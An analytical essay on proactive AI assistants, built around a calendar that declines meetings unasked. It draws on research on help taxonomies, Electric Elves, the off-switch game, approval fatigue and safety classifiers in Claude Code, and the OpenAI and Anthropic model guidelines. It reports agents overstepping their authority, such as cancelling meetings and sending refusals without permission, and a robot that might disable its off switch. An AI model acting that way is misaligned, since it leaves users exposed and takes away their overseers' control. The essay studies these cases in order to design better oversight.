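These labels rank help by how far it departs from the client's plan, which is a poor guide to how much harm it can do. In this example, the calendar's over-help reaches a colleague, although over-help sounds like the mildest departure, and the critical help stays in a draft that she can delete. A designer therefore needs to know the intervention depth as well as the kind of help.

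Falcone and Castelfranchi expect most conflicts over such help to be short, because the contractor means well and the client normally expects some initiative. This is plausible for a human assistant who knows the client's circumstances, but less so for software that knows only her replies. The two researchers give two main reasons why a client might still object. The help may damage her goals, for instance if she had already arranged for a deputy to attend and the refusal cancels the seat. The contractor may also have exceeded its role, which she can resent even if the result is good, as with the skipped approval in Oh and colleagues' study.

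The classification is harder to apply to the original example because the user asked for nothing. Without a request, the calendar can't give literal help. Even the draft is spontaneous, and whether it advances her plan depends on whether she has the plan the calendar inferred. An inferred plan can justify preparing a draft, but it doesn't entitle the calendar to send it.

### An office assistant with limits

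Researchers tried to set such limits in CALO ("Cognitive Agent that Learns and Organizes"), a large project funded by the US defence research agency DARPA. Myers, Berry and colleagues (2007) write in *An Intelligent Personal Assistant for Task and Time Management* that CALO aimed to build an adaptive office assistant, and that one of its main components managed tasks and calendars, learned new procedures and monitored work as it happened.

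Myers and Yorke-Smith (2007), in *Proactive Behavior of a Personal Assistive Agent*, wanted this kind of assistant to anticipate needs, opportunities and problems and act on them unasked. They built on BDI, a standard design for software agents in which a program has beliefs about the world, desires it might pursue and intentions it has settled on. They added a layer that first looks for potentially helpful actions and then decides whether it is appropriate to carry them out.

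The assistant has no projects of its own and may take up only what serves the user. Myers and Yorke-Smith also distinguish helping with a task the user is already doing or has committed to from helping with her general welfare, and they concentrate on the first. Within this limit, the assistant could collect the minutes for a meeting she has accepted, but it could not decline a meeting she hasn't looked at, because she hasn't committed to declining it. What the limit allows, though, depends on how broadly somebody describes her task. If the task is "dealing with my invitations", almost anything the calendar does with an invitation will count as help.

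They also list qualities that proactive behaviour should have. Here is what each would require of the Friday refusal.

| Quality | Question about the Friday refusal |
|---|---|
| Valuable | Would the user herself say that it helped? |
| Pertinent | Does it fit what is happening this week? |
| Competent | Does the calendar know enough to judge this meeting? |
| Unobtrusive | Can it happen without needlessly taking her attention? |
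| Transparent | Can she understand what the calendar did and why? |
| Controllable | Is it within her instructions and open to her inspection? |
| Deferent | Does the calendar give way easily if she disagrees? |
| Anticipatory | Does it take account of needs she will have later? |
| Safe | Would she consider the worst likely result acceptable? |

The list works well in a design review, although its qualities conflict and it doesn't rank them. A calendar that declines an invitation without telling the user is unobtrusive but not transparent. A system can also score well on most of the list while acting without permission. A butler who quietly pays off his employer's brother's debts may be competent, anticipatory and even right, but he had no authority to do it. Only the question about control covers what the user authorised, so I would treat it as a condition to meet before weighing the others.

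### When the system should refuse

An assistant might also refuse an instruction for its user's own good. Guide dogs are the model for this. They learn to obey their handlers, but also to stay put when told to cross in front of a car. Mirsky's *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025) argues that artificial teammates need a similar ability, and grades it by how much autonomy it takes. At the first level, the machine interrupts to ask what an ambiguous instruction means. At the second, it refuses, like the dog at the kerb. At the third, it takes over for a time, as a dog does when it pulls its handler away from an obstacle. At a higher level, it would reject the whole mission.

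Suppose a user has set her calendar to decline everything on Friday afternoons, and an important client who has never written before asks to meet at three that day. The calendar could ask whether she meant to include clients, hold off on declining, or accept on her behalf, which match the first three levels.

*The Intelligent Disobedience Game* (2026) models the idea mathematically as a game between a human leader, who moves first, and a machine follower, which knows more about the hazards. The follower's best strategy achieves intelligent disobedience and still gets the pair to the goal if a safe path exists, and it prevents harm even if there is no such path. The model assumes that the environment never changes, but the paper acknowledges that even the streets where a guide dog works do change.

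The game's more serious assumption, for a calendar, is that we already know which outcomes count as harm. This is reasonable in the street, where dog and handler both want to avoid the car, but on Friday the user may know exactly who the client is and want to say no. If the calendar wrongly holds back her refusal, that correction overrides her just as much as a mistaken initiative would, and she may not find out until the client turns up expecting her. Wrongly accepting is worse, because she then has to back out of a commitment she never made.

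Asking avoids most of this, as long as the calendar shows that it has not yet sent the refusal and lets her insist. The more drastic levels make sense when the harm is severe, imminent and hard to dispute, which is rarely the case with a calendar.

OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* gives a further reason for caution. If OpenAI trained its models to choose which instructions to obey based on the company's own view of what is good for society, it would be deciding moral questions for everyone who uses them. A calendar company that decides which refusals its customers will regret is doing the same on a smaller scale.

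### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised it around five values, the first of which is faithfulness to human intent. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models increasingly need judgment in situations their instructions don't address, which is where most unrequested help happens.

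The new text allows a model to consider what its user would want on reflection, but limits what it may do as a result. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes the example of an angry email that a user might later regret sending. The model can raise the point and help the user think it over, but it should not treat its prediction of what the user might eventually decide as "a decision the ...". I think this rule is especially useful for a team building a habit-learning product, because an 86.4 percent chance that a user will decline is the same kind of prediction.

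According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), OpenAI's Model Spec also covers memory. A model should not store a one-off request as a lasting preference unless the user says so, and it should keep what the user said separate from what it inferred. An inferred preference must never override an explicit instruction of equal or higher rank. When something is unclear, sensitive or expensive, the model should state its assumption or ask. In the Spec's example, an agent pays bills automatically but checks with the user before paying one whose bank details have changed.

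That example is almost too easy, since changed bank details are a familiar sign of fraud. Mowshowitz makes the same complaint about many of the new examples, whose answers are so obvious that they teach little about difficult cases. A first invitation from a client on a Friday afternoon would have been a better test. The ranking rule doesn't settle that case either, because it ranks instructions above inferences and the user has given no instruction about Fridays.

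A developer's instruction can also apply when the user has given none. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that, in the Spec's chain of command, developers direct an application within OpenAI's boundaries, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both. If a calendar company instructs the model to decline whatever it predicts the user will decline, the model would be acting on the company's instruction without the user's permission.

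An earlier version, from October 2025, was blunter about acting unasked. If a user was having trouble with a peer, OpenAI wrote, the model could offer advice but should "in no circumstances" message the peer on its own. The document listed sending emails, spending money, deleting files and passing sensitive data to other services among the side effects a model should keep to a minimum. It also gave an example of what Falcone and Castelfranchi would call critical help, done properly. A user asks the model to delete old promotional emails and unsubscribe her from newsletters. The model proposes to archive the emails instead, so that she can recover them, and to show her the list of newsletters before unsubscribing her.

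The 2026 version moved the principle on side effects from the "root" level to the user level, so users can now override it. Mowshowitz regrets this, though he reports an AI model's assessment that little changes in practice because of what users could already authorise. A rule that models should treat side effects as real, even in what looks like a test, remains at the root level, where users cannot override it.

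Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models relies more on explained judgment and less on ranked rules, but the two documents take similar positions on unrequested action.

| | OpenAI's Model Spec (October 2026) | Anthropic's constitution (January 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Inferred wishes | May inform the help, but never override an explicit instruction of equal or higher rank | Look beyond the literal words to goals and unstated standards, without assuming too much about what the person "really" wants |
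| Side effects | Treat them as real; control and report them, unless the user overrides this | Prefer choices that people can reverse; hold unrequested acts to a higher standard than requested ones |
| When to check | When something is unclear, sensitive or expensive | When there is real ambiguity, and above all just before a potentially destructive step |

They differ most over the drawbacks of asking. The constitution says that waiting for a person can waste a lot of time on long tasks, and that Claude should look for ways to keep working, such as posing a question while making its provisional choices clear and reversible. For the Friday invitation, that would mean drafting the refusal and carrying on with something else. The constitution also says a pause is most likely to be worthwhile just before a destructive action. Sending an email isn't technically destructive, so a model that took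 "destructive" to mean deleting files could send the refusal without pausing. The Spec's phrase "sensitive or expensive" covers a client's invitation better.

Both documents describe intended behaviour. OpenAI writes, in a passage that KIberblick quotes, that its models in production "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". The documents also apply only to the model. If ordinary code sends a refusal whenever a score passes 0.8, no model evaluates that decision.

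### Writing the permission down

A standing authorisation, or permission given once for a class of future actions, would close the gap left by the 18 refusals. The October 2025 version of the Model Spec contains a usable template. OpenAI required a model and its user to share a clear "scope of autonomy", covering which sub-goals the model may pursue, which side effects are acceptable and when it must stop and ask. The model had to stay within that scope even if leaving it seemed to be in the user's interest. OpenAI suggested recording the scope in a form that software can check, with fields such as permitted tools and maximum cost, and required every scope to include a time after which the model would stop.

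For the calendar, the record might look like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Permitted act | Decline, using a wording she has approved |
| Cases | Recurring internal meetings on Fridays after noon |
| Exceptions | Clients, new senders, and any meeting that will make a decision |
| Must ask first | Whenever the calendar can't tell whether an exception applies |
| Report | The same day |
| Expires | At the end of the school term |

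The authorisation expires at the end of term, when her reason for keeping Fridays free, the school run, is most likely to change. Without an expiry date, the authorisation would outlast its purpose, as the habit did.

The 2025 text also warned against a scope so narrow that the user has to confirm trivial actions, since she may get used to confirming everything. The table avoids this by letting the calendar handle routine meetings without her confirmation. The scope it sets is still much narrower than the pattern in her record, which did not distinguish internal meetings from client meetings because no client happened to write.

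### Who is responsible for a wrong refusal

Suppose the calendar has no such authorisation. It estimates an 86.4 percent chance that the user will decline, and sends a refusal to a client who was offering a new contract. The client hires another firm, and the user finds out on Monday.

In a 2004 article, *The responsibility gap*, the philosopher Andreas Matthias explained why it may be hard to blame anyone for what a learning machine does. People normally hold someone responsible for a machine only if that person knew enough about its behaviour and had enough control over it. With an ordinary machine, that person is the manufacturer if the machine is faulty and the operator if it was misused. A machine that learns changes its own rules while it runs, so neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict what it will do in a particular case. Matthias concluded that nobody then meets the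 usual conditions for responsibility, and that society must either give up such machines or accept a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot close.

The Friday refusal seems to fit Matthias's argument, since neither a programmer nor the user wrote a rule about Fridays, but the gap looks smaller if one considers the policy instead of the single email. Even if the 86.4 percent estimate were perfectly accurate, about 14 of every 100 refusals made at that level would be wrong. The company could not have known that this client would be affected, but it could certainly have known that some clients would be. It also chose to let the calendar send email without approval and not to exempt new senders. Those are ordinary decisions by people who had the knowledge and control that Matthias requires for responsibility. His argument has more force when a system learns something that leads to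 a type of error its makers could not have anticipated.

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven approached the problem from the other end in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), by asking what a design needs if people are to remain responsible for it. They wrote mainly with autonomous weapons in mind, but their two conditions are general:

- **Tracking.** The system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of the situation.
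- **Tracing.** It must be possible to trace what the system does to at least one person, somewhere in its design or use, who understands what it can do and understands their own responsibility for it.

The refusal to the client fails on tracking because the calendar responded to the day of the week rather than to the user's reasons. She kept Fridays free to collect her daughter and would have made an exception for a contract, but the calendar would have sent the same refusal whatever her reason had been. Better accuracy alone would not fix this, because a calendar can be right 19 times in 20 just by following the weekday.

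It is less clear whether anyone meets the tracing condition. The user doesn't if she didn't know that the calendar had learned a rule. Someone at the company who set the threshold and knew the error rate might, but in a large team one person may have known the error rate while another decided what the calendar could send. A practical remedy is to name one person who signs off on both the error rate and what the calendar can send.

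The two conditions also show why a human click means less than it seems to. If she approved the refusal on her phone without reading it, a person was in the loop, but she had hardly any understanding to which the refusal could be traced. The calendar could act while she slept and still satisfy tracing much better if she had written the authorisation in the table above.

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish describes how blame for an accident involving an automated system tends to fall on the nearest human operator, who often had little control over it. She compares the operator to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash, but the operator protects the technology and its makers instead of the driver. Her cases include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the crash of Air France Flight 447, in which public accounts focused more on the operators'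 errors than on the systems that had confused them.

The user could easily become a crumple zone. The refusal carried her name, so the client blames her, and her manager asks why she didn't check. If the calendar had posted a notice an hour before sending, the company could add that she had every chance to cancel, even though she was on a plane. Such a notice may do more to shift the blame than to prevent the mistake. A team can check for this by asking, for each warning or confirmation, how many users in her position would have stopped the error. If almost none would have, the feature protects the company from blame but does little to prevent the error.

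### How the law would treat it

The client would most likely be right to treat the refusal as hers. Under agency law, whether one person can act for another depends on whether the principal gave authority, or at least led outsiders to think so. A human secretary with access to her mailbox would probably have this apparent authority. The law reaches the same result more directly for software. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American law from 2006, treats a computer program as an instrument of the person who uses it, not as an agent. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, lets "electronic agents" form a contract even if no person reviewed what they did.

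Declining a meeting usually has no legal effect. It could have one if the invitation contained an offer, because under ordinary contract law a rejection ends the offer. The user could not revive it by explaining that her calendar system had wrongly predicted what she wanted. The UN's Model Law on Automated Contracting (2024) generally attributes an automated action to the person who uses the system. However, the other party may be unable to rely on an action that this person could not reasonably have expected, if the other party knew or should have known that. Here, the client saw a polite, normal refusal and had no reason to suspect anything. The model law also has no binding force until a country enacts it.

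Blaming the software is unlikely to help her. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The ruling comes from a small-claims body and doesn't bind other courts. It also concerned a company's own chatbot talking to a customer. Still, a business that lets an assistant write to its clients should expect a similar ruling.

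The client has lost nothing, so the main dispute is between the user and the company that made the calendar. Consumer law offers the user limited help. EU rules require a digital service to match its contract and what a consumer can reasonably expect, and a calendar that declines meetings without permission arguably does neither. The remedies are a repair, a lower price or the end of the contract, while compensation for other losses depends on national law. Somebody who uses the calendar to deal with clients may not count as a consumer at all.

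The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly includes software, and a court deciding whether a product is defective must consider the effect of the product's ability to keep learning after sale. The Friday rule is a good example of such learning. But the directive compensates people for death, injury, damaged property and lost private data, not for a lost contract. She would have to rely on her contract with the company, and software terms commonly exclude liability for lost business.

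Any claim would also need evidence of what she had authorised and why the calendar sent the refusal. If the calendar kept no record of the prediction that led to the refusal, she could show little more than that the message went out under her name.

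## Keeping the user able to see, stop and undo

A log of the calendar's predictions might help the user in a dispute over the lost client, but it would help her more on the day of the refusal, when she could still phone the client and apologise. Users have six main ways to control a system that acts without being asked, and each works at a different moment and fails for a different reason.

| Means | In the Friday example | How it can fail |
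|---|---|---|
| Visible reasons and memory | The draft cites her 18 refusals, and a page lists every rule the calendar has learned | She never opens the page |
| Direct start and dismissal | She can ask for a draft when none appears, or wave one away | The calendar takes "not now" to mean "never" |
| Approval gate | The calendar sends nothing until she agrees | She agrees without reading |
| Cancellation window | The calendar gives notice and waits an hour | She is on a plane |
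| Undo | She puts the meeting back in her diary | The client has already read the refusal |
| Narrowing or withdrawing a permission | She limits the rule to internal meetings, or ends it | A refusal already in the queue still goes out |

Deleting a memory takes more than removing the rule the system learned. If the user removes the Friday rule but the calendar keeps the 20 replies it was inferred from, the calendar will infer the rule again when the next invitation arrives. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), people can tell Muse to "forget" specific things it has learned. A team that copies this feature has to decide whether forgetting a rule also deletes the evidence for it.

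Undo has a similar limit. Software can reverse a change to its own data, but once a message has reached somebody else, it can only help the user repair the mistake, for example with a second email. A button beside a sent refusal should therefore read "write to the organiser again" rather than "undo".

Designers knew most of these methods before agents could send email. *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* (2019), by Saleema Amershi and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, condensed more than 150 earlier recommendations into 18 guidelines, which 49 design practitioners checked against 20 popular products. Several concern control. A system should be easy to call on, dismiss and correct, make clear why it did something, and do less when unsure of the user's goal. It should also tell users when it changes, and give them global controls over what it monitors and how it behaves.

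These are still good rules, but they mostly depend on the user being in front of a screen. A listener can skip a song that a music service wrongly recommends, but a user can't stop a refusal that the system already sent overnight. The guideline on correction mentions recovering from errors, but none of the 18 covers what a system should do if the user doesn't answer, how long a permission lasts, or what the user should see first after the system has acted for her overnight.

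### When nobody answers

Researchers at the University of Southern California ran into the first of these problems in 2000 with a project called Electric Elves. Each member of a research group had a software agent that rescheduled meetings, put its user forward to give talks and ordered lunch. The agent contacted its user through a desktop computer or a handheld device. The project became a standard example of adjustable autonomy, in which the user and the system hand decisions to each other as circumstances change.

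As Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2002) recount in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, each agent first learned two sets of rules from its user's answers. One predicted what the user would want, and the other determined when to ask. An agent that decided to ask then waited indefinitely, while the user's colleagues sat in the meeting room without any news. The team added a time limit, so that an agent acted by itself after five minutes of silence. This helped, but when the agents ran around the clock they made some memorable mistakes:

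- One cancelled a meeting with the division director because it had generalised too far from its examples.
- One cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the time limit forced it to choose.
- One postponed a meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time. It was applying a learned rule correctly but ignored the nuisance to everyone else.
- One volunteered Tambe for a presentation he didn't want to give, again after a time-out.

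Handing a decision to the user once fails if the user doesn't respond. The time limit fails because it returns the decision to the agent, which had often asked because it wasn't good enough to decide. The pattern continued after the project ended. AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent* notes that OpenAI's 2025 agent could ask for feedback and, in some cases, carry on if the user gave none.

Scerri and colleagues replaced the single hand-over with a planned sequence of steps. An agent might ask the user, postpone the meeting by 15 minutes if no answer came, ask again, and only then decide for itself. To choose a sequence, it weighed how good each party's decision was likely to be, how soon the user would probably answer, how much the delay would inconvenience the others, and how much disruption postponing would cause. The table shows the expected utility they calculated for some simple sequences.

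| Situation | Act at once | Ask and wait indefinitely | Ask, then act | Ask, postpone, then act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small meeting, user in the office | 14.8 | −277 | 41.9 | 42.05 |
| Small meeting, user away from the department | 14.8 | −60 million | 31.4 | 28.0 |
| Large meeting, user away and only a passive participant | 14.6 | −2 × 10¹⁷ | 14.6 | 7.7 |

Waiting looks disastrous because the model assumes the harm from it grows exponentially. No sequence is best in every situation. Asking helps a lot when the user is at her desk, where the team estimated an average response time of five minutes, but adds nothing when she is away from a large meeting that hardly needs her.

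Planning ahead also addressed the problem of the meeting that moved almost 50 times, since one long delay is less disruptive than many short ones. The new agents never repeated the four mistakes. Over seven months they monitored nearly 700 meetings, and for most users they made at least half of the postponements themselves. These results are encouraging, but the users belonged to the group that built the system. Besides planning sequences, the new version also added an explicit, large penalty for wrong cancellations, which may have done as much to protect the director's meeting.

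Users could also impose constraints that no calculation could override. Some barred their agents from moving meetings to lunchtime, and some required the agent to ask in certain situations. The agent had to avoid any situation in which the constraints ruled out every action. The agents also influenced their users, some of whom began arriving a minute or two early in case their agent decided they were late and postponed the meeting.

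The calculation is different for the calendar assistant because an unanswered invitation does little harm until shortly before the meeting. Under Scerri and colleagues' rule, an agent should take a decision back only when the expected harm of waiting longer outweighs the advantage of having the user decide. The calendar could ask on Wednesday, try her phone on Thursday, and on Friday morning send the organiser a holding reply whose wording she approved long before. After that it should leave the invitation alone. That way, its last action is fairly harmless and doesn't rely on the guess that led it to ask her.

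### What a question is worth

Electric Elves assumed that a user who answered would answer correctly. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) presents a well-known AI safety model that starts from the same assumption. A robot's goal is to serve a person, but it is unsure what she wants. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let her either allow it or switch the robot off. Acting at once includes any way of bypassing her, such as a calendar assistant sending something without her approval.

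Let U be the value of the action to her, where doing nothing is worth 0. A robot that decides alone gets the average value of acting, E[U], or 0 if that is higher. If it defers to someone who always chooses well, she allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. Deferring is therefore never worse:

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

The two sides are equal only if the robot is sure whether the action is good or bad for her. If it is unsure, her decision gives it information.

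Suppose a correct refusal is worth 1 and a wrong one −5, a different scale from the one used for the Friday invitation earlier. With an 86.4 percent chance of being right:

- Acting: 0.864 × 1 + 0.136 × (−5) = 0.184
- Deferring: 0.864 × 1 + 0.136 × 0 = 0.864

The difference, 0.68, is the total expected harm from wrong refusals, which a perfect user would prevent. Real users are imperfect, and each kind of imperfection lowers the value of asking in a different way.

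| What changes | Value of deferring | Deferring beats acting if |
|---|---|---|
| She gives the wrong answer in a share e of all cases | 0.864 − 1.544e | She errs less than 44% of the time |
| She approves every correct refusal but stops only a share c of the wrong ones | 0.184 + 0.68c | She stops any at all, and asking is free |
| She fails to answer in a share q of cases, and silence means no | 0.864 × (1 − q) | She answers more than 21% of the time |
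| Each question costs her k in time and attention | 0.864 − k | k is below 0.68 |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model a milder kind of error, in which people make mistakes mostly when little is at stake. They accept that some people shouldn't have an off switch, such as a toddler riding alone to preschool in a self-driving car. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game*, a follow-up from 2017, extends the result to any beliefs and any kind of irrationality, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

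The row about silence depends on how the system treats an unanswered question. If she leaves half the questions unanswered, deferring is worth 0.432 when silence means no and 0.524 when it means yes. Yes scores higher because acting without her still has a small positive value, but this assumes that a wrong refusal is worth −5. If it is worse than about −6.4, acting without her does harm on average, and silence should mean no. Nobody knows the value of a wrong refusal that precisely, so "no" is the safer reading unless she has agreed otherwise.

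An overconfident system will also ask too rarely. If the calendar estimated a 99 percent chance that it was right, it would put the value of asking at only 0.05, and even a slight annoyance would make it act alone. That estimate might come from a habit that ended last month. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that overconfident agents are hard to correct and underconfident ones are ineffective, so designers cannot just make a system doubt everything. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) similarly finds that, with a person who reasons imperfectly, a robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain.

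The model assumes that the robot can learn what the person wants only from her decision. This is a gap for assistants with access to email, because a calendar assistant could search her messages for the reason she keeps Fridays free and conclude that it no longer needs to ask. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this kind of case, in which a robot might disable the switch, learn more and then decide for itself.

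### The rules in Dots, Duet and Muse

The three best-known proactive agents all combine approval by the user with other limits.

| | May do without asking | When the user must agree | Other limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Dots | Background research with read-only tools | Whenever her Custom Rules require it | Custom Rules can block actions; changing a password stays with her |
| Anthropic's Duet | Monitor connected apps and brief her | Before it acts on her behalf | One classifier approves actions; another checks messages for leaks of sensitive information |
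| Meta's Muse | Lower-risk tasks she has already authorised | Before sensitive actions, such as an email or a purchase | A separate agent, the Sentinel, checks whatever Muse sends to the internet |

OpenAI sets the rules for Dots, according to Keverenge. An Activity View also lets the user watch and redirect a Dot's work. Muse has a full audit trail of what it has done and plans to do, and Meta lets people choose whether Muse can only read their mail or also send it. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) adds that a permission can cover a single task, service, transaction or period of time. Such a permission is close to the written authorisation proposed earlier for Friday refusals.

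Anthropic writes that Duet checks with the user before acting on her behalf, and also that its classifier approves actions. The classifier, a model that judges each action before it happens, may well stop a dangerous step, but its approval doesn't mean the user has agreed. A buyer should find out which actions need the user's approval and which need only the classifier's.

All three products distinguish reading from acting, but a rule that lists particular actions can miss the Friday refusal. Declining an invitation in a calendar is neither an email nor a purchase, although most calendars then notify the organiser. A rule based on an action's effects is safer. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise & Edu* release notes describe such a default for connected apps. ChatGPT may read from them freely but asks before doing anything that has a meaningful effect outside ChatGPT, could expose sensitive information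 or is hard to undo. Refusing a client has a meaningful outside effect and is probably hard to undo.

### Less approval and more interruption

In February 2026 Anthropic published measurements of how people supervise Claude Code, its programming agent. The Decoder reports that new users let it run without any manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions, and that the share passes 40 percent after roughly 750 sessions. Interruptions also rose over the same range, from about 5 percent of work steps to around 9 percent. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, in which experienced users stop approving each step and instead intervene when something looks wrong.

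If so, users who approve fewer actions don't necessarily have less control, but the figures have other possible explanations. People who reach 750 sessions may have differed from the start from those who gave up after 20. Anthropic also pointed out, in the text The Greek Courier reposted as *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), that manual approval was the default at the time. Part of the shift may therefore be users changing the settings to suit a preference they already had. And users who approve every step can refuse a bad one without interrupting, so part of the rise in interruptions may be objections they would earlier have made by refusing approval.

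Neither rate directly measures control, which would require knowing what share of harmful steps users stopped in time, with and without approval prompts. The finding also applies poorly to a calendar assistant that works overnight. A programmer can interrupt Claude Code because she is watching it, or at least has it open on her screen.

Agents now do some of the checking themselves. According to Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice*, users interrupt Claude only slightly more often on complex tasks than on simple ones, while Claude checks in roughly twice as often. This is useful, but it depends on the agent noticing that it is unsure, so it offers little protection against the overconfident calendar described above.

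### Approval fatigue

Prompts lose their value when people stop reading them, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue. The best evidence comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which reports that users approved 97 percent of permission prompts. Most of the commands were probably safe, so that figure alone proves little, and Anthropic also ran an experiment. A research firm gave 1,053 paid testers coding work and, partway through each session, replaced one prompt with a request to approve a clearly dangerous command. The testers didn't know which behaviour the study was measuring.

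The testers stopped the dangerous command in 143 cases (13.6 percent), while an automated classifier blocked it in 937 (89 percent). The testers' rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. They stopped only six commands that the classifier let through, so adding their review would have raised the total from 937 to 943.

Anthropic had a product to justify, and the testers might have been more careful on their own projects, but neither fact easily explains the decline within sessions. If the calendar's user caught wrong refusals at the testers' overall rate, asking her would be worth about 0.09 instead of 0.68, before subtracting the annoyance of being asked. If she caught only 5 percent, it would be worth about 0.03.

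Too many prompts also lead people to turn them off. Anthropic found that 62 percent of users had at some point bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. Meta executives told Axios that they also worried about reflexive approval, and designed Muse to let lower-risk tasks proceed once the user has authorised them.

A team can look for fatigue in its own records by comparing how often users reject proposals with how often the proposals are wrong. If 13.6 percent of the calendar's drafts are wrong and the user rejects only 3 percent of all drafts, she catches at most 22 percent of the wrong ones, even if every rejection is justified.

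Anthropic's remedy was to have the classifier review most actions, and to return to manual approval after it blocked three in a row or twenty in a session. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3 percent of those with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those with the classifier. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users had chosen their own mode and a model graded the harm. The approach also suits programming better than answering invitations, because a classifier can recognise a command that deletes a database, but a polite refusal looks the same whether or not the user wanted to go.

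Asking users to approve bigger decisions may work better than asking them less often. Claude Code can present a whole plan for approval before it starts, and users reject 39 percent of plans, compared with 3 percent of single permission requests. The gap suggests that people read the plans, though plans might also need changing more often. The calendar assistant could likewise list, on Monday morning, the four meetings it proposes to decline that week, with unfamiliar senders at the top. If a client wrote on Thursday about meeting on Friday afternoon, the assistant would still need to ask the user separately.

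## Testing whether unrequested help is worth having

A Monday list of proposed refusals gives the user fewer prompts, but she might still be better off without it. Most tests of AI agents can't settle whether she is, because they give the agent a task and score the result. A proactive system has to decide whether there is a task, and for most of the day the right decision is to do nothing. If a test includes only moments when the user wanted help, a system that makes suggestions constantly can get a perfect score.

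### Why most offers can be unwelcome

Suppose a system evaluates 1,000 moments in a user's working week, and she wants help in 50 of them. The system offers help in 80 percent of those 50 moments and in 5 percent of the other 950.

| | She wants help | She doesn't | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **System offers help** | 40 | 47.5 | 87.5 |
| **System stays silent** | 10 | 902.5 | 912.5 |

She welcomes only 40 of the 87.5 offers, or 46 percent. The 5 percent error rate applies to the moments when she doesn't want help, which are 19 times as common as the moments when she does. Even if the system caught all 50 moments when she wants help, she would welcome only 51 percent of its offers. Cutting the false alarm rate from 5 percent to 1 percent instead would raise the share to 81 percent.

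As with Claude Tag, overall accuracy is misleading. This system is right in 94.25 percent of moments, but one that never spoke would be right slightly more often. *Proactive Service Agents*, a survey of the field by Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026), therefore recommends that evaluators first report how often users need help, and that they count false interventions per hour. The system in the example would average about 1.2 unwanted offers an hour over a 40-hour week.

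Whether 46 percent is good enough depends on what each offer is worth. The threshold worked out earlier for proposing a draft was 50 percent, so this system would leave its user slightly worse off than if it made no offers. A fall detector has a much lower threshold and could easily meet it with the same 46 percent.

### Several simulated days

Oh and colleagues built Proactivity-Gym to test agents over a longer period, so that what an agent does on Monday affects what happens on Friday. It has 10 scenarios, each covering 7 to 10 simulated days, with working tools, a clock and a user played by a language model.

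In one scenario, a man called Jordan asks whether a monitor really costs £150. A good agent confirms the price, checks that the monitor fits his desk, notices that his laptop needs a £10 cable, and prepares a purchase for £160. The next morning it should put the purchase first, because orders close at noon, and postpone discussing the warranty, which can wait. Later the wrong cable arrives and the monitor's price falls, and the agent should notice both. The scenarios also include opportunities that have already passed, where the agent should do nothing.

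Every scenario has three versions of the user. In Jordan's case, the "Reviewer" must approve both the saved plan and the order, the "Planner" lets the agent save the plan but not buy anything, and the "Operator" also lets it spend the £160. The same purchase is therefore correct only for the Operator.

The researchers tested nine models in 23 combinations of model and harness, which is the software that gives a model its tools and memory. They ran each combination 90 times, covering every scenario three times with each user. Claude Opus 5 did best on average.

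| Measure | What earns credit | Claude Opus 5 | Other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task capability | Finding needs and doing the work well | 65.1 out of 100 | About 21 to 55 |
| Temporal allocation | Choosing the urgent task and explicitly postponing the other | 51.7% | Below 20% |
| Intervention depth | Going as far as this user wanted | 52.4% | 39% to 51% |

The temporal score gives an agent no credit for leaving the less urgent task for later unless it says it is doing so. Across all combinations, agents chose the right task to do first in 44 percent of cases but explicitly postponed the other in only 11 percent. An agent with a low score may therefore have chosen the right task but never mentioned the second one. The score also depended heavily on the harness. Opus 5 scored 41 percent in Claude Code and 62 percent in OpenClaw, so a team needs to test its whole product rather than rely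 on the model's results elsewhere.

Many depth errors came from agents doing too little. When the user had delegated the action, agents made no valid attempt at it in 77 percent of cases, and even Opus 5 made none in 46 percent. Capability correlated only weakly with depth (0.34), which suggests that a more capable model would not by itself solve the problem. Giving GPT-5.6 Sol much more reasoning raised its capability score from 50 to 59 but its depth score only from about 51 to 54 percent.

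### What 30 people accepted

Oh and colleagues also showed 14 scenarios to 30 people, most of them students and all familiar with AI models. In three of the scenarios, the agent could help immediately or overnight. Participants accepted correct help in 26.7 percent of cases when it competed with their current work, for example by using up the AI allowance they needed to finish a job application. They accepted overnight help in 97.8 percent of cases, even though they would have to correct it in the morning.

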